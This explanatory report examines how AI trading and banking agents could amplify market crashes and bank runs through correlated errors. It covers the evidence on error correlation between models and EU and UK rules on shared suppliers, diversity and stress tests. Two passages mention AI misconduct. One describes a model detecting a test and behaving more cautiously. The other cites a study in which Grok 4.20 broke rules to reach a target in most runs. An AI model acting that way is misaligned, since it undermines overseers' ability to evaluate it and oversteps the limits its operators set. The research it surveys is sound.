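The simulation therefore plausibly explains how a crash could happen. It can't show how likely one is, because that depends on how many real agents hold the same share, a figure nobody has published.

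### When shared commentary is wrong

Agreement among agents is often useful. If a share worth $120 trades at $100 and every agent buys it, the price reaches $120 sooner. Ross and colleagues mixed language models with traders who bought and sold at random, in a market where the true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. The higher the proportion of language models among the traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

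Every agent then saw the same eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the published estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but with the misleading commentary the proportion fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

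Random traders did better because they ignored the commentary and their mistakes cancelled out. The agents all erred in the same direction, so each additional agent made the price worse.

This was an extreme test. All the commentary gave the same message throughout, combining a false claim with an instruction to trade on the lower estimate. Each setting had only three runs. Real investors usually read conflicting opinions, which the models handled well.

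### Do AI agents herd less than people?

Some research, however, suggests that AI agents herd less than people, meaning they are less likely to ignore their own information and copy others. In a Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a well-known herding experiment in which participants traded one after another. Each had a private hint about an asset's value and could see what earlier participants had done. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), AI agents followed their own hint 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the finance professionals in the original experiment. Chains of copying appeared in up to 9% of the agents' decisions and about 20% of the people's.

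This is consistent with the market simulations. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own hint, so agents could agree only by copying. In the simulated crash, the agents all read the same headline and reached the same conclusion without copying one another. Trusting their own information protects agents well against herding, but it does not help when they all have the same information.

Real markets contain both situations. Agents that analyse different companies' accounts would probably behave like those in the Federal Reserve study, while agents that subscribe to the same news feed would behave more like those in the simulated crash. The type of information also affects how agents behave. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes one experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings when their instructions included them, and another, with up to 1,000 agents on a simulated social network,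 in which optimism spread and produced price bubbles.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that early-2025 models priced an asset closer to its true value than people usually do, and differed less from one another. This helps pricing in ordinary conditions, but it also means that when the models share a mistaken view, fewer buyers disagree with it.

### Faster runs on banks

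Banks keep only part of their deposits in cash, so a bank can fail if too many customers withdraw at once. In his November speech, Barr described agents that watch interest rates and signs of trouble at banks and quickly move their owners' deposits. Bot Mutiny reports that a run could develop in minutes if many agents moved deposits at the same time. Barr presented this as a possibility, and no such run has happened.

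Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits and $15 billion in cash, and can raise another $5 billion an hour by borrowing against its assets. If customers withdraw $20 billion over an eight-hour day, the bank can pay, because it has up to $55 billion available by the end of the day. If AI agents withdraw the same $20 billion in ten minutes, the bank has less than $16 billion available and runs out of cash, even though its assets are sound.

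Bank runs were already fast before AI agents. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion and requested about $100 billion more for the next day, when regulators closed the bank. Most of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 limit on American deposit insurance. Customers with less than that have little reason to run, and a well-designed agent would take this into account.

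Agents could also weaken banks without any panic. Many people leave savings in accounts that pay almost nothing. If a bank pays 0.5% on $40 billion of such savings and agents move a fifth of it to accounts that pay 4%, the bank has to replace $8 billion. Borrowing that money at 4% would cost $280 million a year more than the bank paid the savers. The savers would be better off, but the bank would have less profit to absorb losses.

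Some agents might cause runs by overreacting to rare losses. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, simulated investors that used a simple form of reinforcement learning to decide whether to stay in a fund or withdraw. They withdrew too often. For example, suppose withdrawing always returns $1, while staying returns nothing 2% of the time and $1.10 otherwise. Staying is better on average, at about $1.08. But a program that values staying at $1.10, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, will lower it to $0.99 after one failure. It then withdraws almost every time, so it rarely gets the results that would correct its estimate.

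Language models in the same research were less coordinated but more unpredictable, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. The weaker coordination makes a simultaneous run less likely, but banks would find the agents' behaviour harder to plan for.

Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that agents will soon sweep deposits out of banks. This seems right for now, because an agent needs access to the old account and an open account elsewhere, and most customers have not arranged either. But a standing instruction removes the inertia, since a customer has to set it up only once.

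### The missing data on agents' share of trading

There is no reliable public figure for the share of trades, payments or deposits that AI agents control. Without one, nobody can calculate an HHI for agents in any major market or say how closely a market resembles the 400-agent simulation.

The available numbers do not measure how much money agents move. About 0.5% of Robinhood's customers have agent accounts, but that figure does not show how much those accounts trade. The British survey counted the firms that use agents to trade or make payments but did not measure the amounts involved, and one large bank could move more money than all the other firms combined.

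Data on correlation are just as scarce. A long-standing measure of herding, which Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny developed for pension funds, compares the share of traders who are buying one stock with the average across all stocks, after a correction for chance. If half of all agents are usually buyers but 80% are buying Ford, the measure for Ford is about 0.3 before the correction. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applies this or a similar measure to live trading by agents, and none that records coordination between agents at different firms.

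The closest evidence from real markets is indirect. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study in which orders for the shares of hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, as would be expected if many investors had begun asking the same models for advice. But other things changed in markets around the same time, and those investors were mostly people using a chatbot, not agents trading for them.

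Central banks are starting to run their own experiments. The Bank of England was already simulating herding by AI agents in April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which began in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare how language models and rule-based programs manage investment portfolios under the same conditions, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project has not yet reported results, and because it is a simulation, it will not show what share of the real market AI agents control.

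## Diversity requirements and rules for shared suppliers

If a market depends too heavily on a few AI systems, regulators could impose a diversity requirement, which would make firms, or the market as a whole, use different models, suppliers, data or goals. Existing law is milder, and mostly lets regulators supervise the suppliers that many firms share and makes firms plan for losing them.

### Why safe choices for each firm can endanger the market

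The theory comes from research on banks. In *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Beale, Rand and colleagues modelled banks that divide their money among several kinds of asset. Each bank is safest if it spreads its money evenly, but if all banks do this, they hold the same portfolio and fail together. Wagner's *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (2010) likewise found that diversification makes each bank safer but a systemic crisis more likely.

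Suppose two banks each hold $100 million of loans and can each absorb a loss of $10 million. They can lend in two independent markets, each of which has a 90% chance of no losses in a given year, an 8% chance of losing 12% and a 2% chance of losing 30%. A bank that lends in only one market fails if that market has either loss. A bank that splits its loans evenly survives a 12% loss in one market, which costs it $6 million, but fails if both markets lose 12% or either loses 30%.

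| | Each bank lends in a different market | Both banks split their loans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail in the same year | 1% | 4.6% |

Each bank would choose to split its loans, but society is better off if the banks specialise, provided that a joint failure costs more than five times as much as one bank failing alone.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) applied similar reasoning to algorithms. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their result as showing that everyone can end up worse off when firms adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each firm has, because the firms then all make the same mistakes.

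Suppose the best model misjudges 5% of news stories and the second best misjudges 8%. If every firm picks the best one, they all misjudge the same 5%. If half had to use the other model, the average error rate would rise to 6.5%, but all firms would misjudge the same story only 0.4% of the time if the two models erred independently. At a correlation of 0.40, which Begin and colleagues measured between model families, that figure would be 2.8%. Variety would still nearly halve the shared mistakes, but firms would make more mistakes overall.

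Raghavan has since become less concerned about shared algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that some common objections to them fail and that the others are not decisive. The paper discusses decisions about individual people, such as hiring and lending. The case against shared models is probably stronger in a market, where each sale lowers the price for the next seller.

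### Five possible requirements

| Requirement | Who could measure it, and at what level | How a firm could evade it | Status in the EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one system's share of trading | A trading venue or regulator, for each share or token | Run the same model under several product names | Idea |
| Second model or supplier for critical functions | The firm's supervisor, for each function | Sign a contract with a backup and never test it | Exit plans are law, but a second supplier is not compulsory |
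| Different data sources | The firm's supervisor, for each type of decision | Buy several feeds that resell the same data | Idea as a market-wide rule, though some firms do it by choice |
| Varied goals or response times | A regulator, across all agents in a market | Register a random delay, then shorten it | Research question |
| Higher capital for crowded strategies | Bank supervisors, from positions across all firms | Move the strategy to a fund outside banking rules | Academic proposal |

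A cap on trading share would need data that venues do not have, because orders are not labelled with the model that chose them. The cap would also have to apply to models rather than companies, because competing systems can run on the same model.

Economists have proposed capital charges of this kind for banks. Acharya (2009) argued that a bank should hold more capital if its risks are closely correlated with other banks'. But the charge itself could cause a sell-off. Suppose a bank must hold $10 million in capital against a position, or $13 million once the position becomes crowded. Every bank with such a position then has to raise another $3 million in capital or sell, and many may sell at once. Phasing in the charge over several months would reduce this risk.

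Wang and Saxena's simulation provides some support for varied response times, which raised the number of agents needed to cause a simulated crash. Firms would resent a compulsory delay, because whoever sells first after bad news gets the best price.

Varied goals are harder to judge. In April, Breeden (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank of England's simulations could explore how agents' goals should take account of public policy. Rewarding agents for being different may not be enough. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rules of the game rewarded different ones, although people in the same position did vary their choices.

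### Do different suppliers make different mistakes?

Making agents less alike increases diversity much more than adding more of them. At a correlation of 0.68, close to what Begin and colleagues found between copies of one model, ten agents are equivalent to 1.40 independent ones, and fifty are equivalent to only 1.46. If the correlation fell to 0.3, ten agents would be equivalent to 2.70. A rule that makes firms use different suppliers is therefore useful only if it reduces the correlation, and the evidence on whether it does is fairly discouraging.

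*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when from different companies, so competition to build the best model may be reducing diversity.

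A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A regulator who counted company names would have treated them as independent.

Newer studies found similar results. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mix of exam questions and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same company's family and 0.46 between models in different families. Ten agents would be equivalent to 1.74 independent ones at a correlation of 0.53 and 1.95 at 0.46, so changing supplier added very little independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge short texts and calculated that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. Even when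 all nine gave the same answer on the main test, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Forecasting is closer to what a trading agent does. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong, but the paper reports that the usual figure for human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3.

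The highest correlation, 0.96, comes from share tips. *Unanimously Bullish* analyses daily calls that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made on 24 large American-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three gave a Buy or Sell on the same stock, the calls were unanimous Buys 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. Three models that nearly always issue Buy calls must be right or wrong together, so a correlation this high is almost automatic.

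| Source | Task | Correlation of errors between models | Ten such agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Judging short texts | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Chen | Exam questions, different families | 0.38–0.46 | 1.9–2.3 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | Live share tips | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The share tips are the most relevant evidence but also the narrowest. One person collected them, most of the stocks were in technology, and the sample covers one steep fall in the market. The calculation also excludes days when a model's call was "hold". However, 27.5% of all DeepSeek's calls were Sells, compared with 1.8% of Claude's, so a mixture of these models might behave less uniformly than the 0.96 suggests.

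### What an average correlation can miss

Suppose a regulator measures three models over many days and finds that each is wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two models' errors. Both of the following markets could produce this result, even though it looks like perfect diversity. In each market, four kinds of day are equally common.

| Kind of day | Market 1: models that are wrong | Market 2: models that are wrong |
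|---|---|---|
| First | None | A, B and C |
| Second | A and B | A only |
| Third | A and C | B only |
| Fourth | B and C | C only |

In both markets, any two of the three models are wrong together on a quarter of days, exactly as often as if they were independent. But all three are never wrong together in the first market, while in the second they are all wrong on a quarter of days. A regulator worried about crashes needs to know the chance that all the models fail at once, and pairwise correlations do not determine it.

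Chen found such a gap in a larger test of 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems are a small sample.

The choice of baseline also matters. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that apparent excess agreement between models can virtually disappear under a different definition of independence. For instance, most models would be expected to miss a hard question, so an analyst who allows for difficulty will find less agreement left to explain. Firms subject to a diversity requirement would have an obvious reason to argue for the baseline that makes their models look most independent. For market stability, though, the cause of the agreement is less important than its effect. If every agent misjudges a headline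 and sells, the price falls whether the error came from shared training or from the difficulty of the headline.

Regulators would do better to test models for the particular failure that worries them than to count model names. A supervisor could keep a private set of false headlines, show them to the agents of every large firm, and record how many would sell the same share. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) supports this approach. In its experiment, the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families. Replacing one model's verdict with a second opinion raised accuracy by 10.0 points where their errors overlapped least and by 3.0 points where they overlapped most, although the study compared only six arrangements.

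### What the EU and UK require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025. Before a firm signs a technology contract for a critical function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on that supplier elsewhere. The firm must also keep a register of its technology contracts and have a tested exit plan for critical services, but DORA does not cap any supplier's share.

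DORA also lets the EU's financial authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. They can inspect a supplier, make recommendations and fine it for failing to cooperate. As a last resort, national regulators can make firms suspend or end their use of the supplier. The EU has designated 19 suppliers so far, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

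Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury can designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24*. The regulators recommend a supplier and the Treasury decides whether to designate it, a process HM Treasury (2024) expects to take around six months. The regulators can then demand information from the supplier, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it.

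| Date of designation | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2026 | Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Oracle |
| Announced 17 November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

The first group comes from the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and the second from Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). BlackRock is on the list because many institutions manage their investments with its Aladdin software.

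None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI. Breeden told the Treasury Committee that an AI supplier could qualify if its failure threatened financial stability. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell access to AI models through their clouds. But the regime covers only a supplier's systemic services to finance, so designating a supplier does not automatically cover every model it sells.

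The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In April its chair, Meg Hillier, complained of "apparent inertia" at the Treasury, as Bruce reported. The Treasury has since dealt with the big cloud companies but not the specialist AI developers.

Designation can make a supplier more reliable, but it does not reduce firms' dependence on that supplier, and may increase it if firms treat designation as a mark of quality. Firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, and Linklaters reports that British firms will have to tell regulators more about those suppliers from 2027. This could eventually provide some of the missing data on how many firms rely on each model.

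### Whether an exit plan would work

An exit plan sets out how a firm would replace a supplier that fails, raises its prices or withdraws a product. For an AI model, the firm needs copies of its instructions and test cases, a replacement it has already tested, and enough time to switch. If the provider gives 90 days' notice before retiring a model, and the firm needs 120 days to approve another, the agent will be unavailable for 30 days.

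A backup that is ready to run immediately gives much better protection against outages. If two providers are each down 1% of the time, a firm that relies on one loses about 88 hours of service a year. A firm that can switch between them loses less than one hour if their failures are independent. But if half of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud service they share, the firm still loses about 44 hours. Wraight reports that Form3, one of the designated suppliers, runs its payment service on several clouds at once for this reason.

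Exit plans can also fail because too many firms have the same one. Suppose a provider with 40% of the market goes down and all its customers switch to the others. The remaining providers, which were serving 60%, suddenly have two-thirds more work and may fail too. A supervisor can discover this problem only by comparing firms' plans, since each plan looks sound by itself.

A second supplier is much less useful against wrong answers. Agents with a backup model will still sell on a false headline if the backup would also have sold.

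### Stress tests for AI

In a conventional stress test, a regulator describes a recession or market crash and each bank calculates whether it has enough capital to survive. The Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests for market shocks. Breeden replied that the Bank considers stress tests valuable. Besides the herding simulations described earlier, the Bank is analysing scenarios for AI's wider economic effects and adding AI to its cyber and operational resilience tests, but none of this is yet a compulsory test of firms' own agents.

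Such a test would have to combine the agents' actions across firms. Suppose a regulator gives five firms the same false headline, and each firm's agents respond by selling $40 million of one share within ten minutes. Each firm can afford its own loss, so it passes individually. But together they sell $200 million in a period when buyers normally take $100 million, so the market might not absorb the sales. The regulator could then ask the firms to slow their sales or add a way to halt them quickly, and repeat the test.

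Test results would go out of date quickly, because a provider can change its model a week later. A model might also detect a test and behave more cautiously than usual, as Gemini did when it recognised the hoax tweet about Barack Obama. Regulators would need new scenarios for each test, and would probably have to retest after major model updates.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, consider supervision after the event ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI and want more active regulation. A stress test fits that approach better than designation alone because it can expose a shared fault before anyone loses money.

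### What diversity costs

A diversity requirement can force a firm to use a worse model. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 never broke the rules to reach a target, while Grok 4.20 did so in most runs. A bank that had to switch from Claude to Grok would reduce the risk of many firms depending on the same model, but greatly increase the risk of its own agent breaking rules.

A firm could instead combine several models and follow the majority, but this often performs worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but wrong answers sometimes won the vote. By contrast, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a varied group with lower average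 accuracy beat a stronger group whose members shared the same error. Variety seems to help when the models are about equally good and fail on different questions.

Every extra supplier also has to be secured. If each has a 2% chance a year of a breach that exposes a bank's data, a bank with five suppliers has a nearly 10% chance of at least one breach a year. Large suppliers can spend more on security and spare capacity, so smaller ones may be less reliable. Moving from a provider that is down 1% of the time to one that is down 3% would add about 175 hours of downtime a year.

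Small firms would find the requirement hardest to meet. If testing and maintaining a second model costs $200,000 a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a bank with $1 billion in revenue and 4% for a payments start-up with $5 million. Some start-ups might close or sell themselves to larger rivals, which would increase concentration among the firms that deploy agents.

Regulators could exempt small firms from a diversity requirement, but they would still have to deal with small investors. Robinhood's in-app agents all run on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and no single customer trades enough to affect the market. The requirement would have to apply to the broker, which can see how many agents use each model and which shares they hold.
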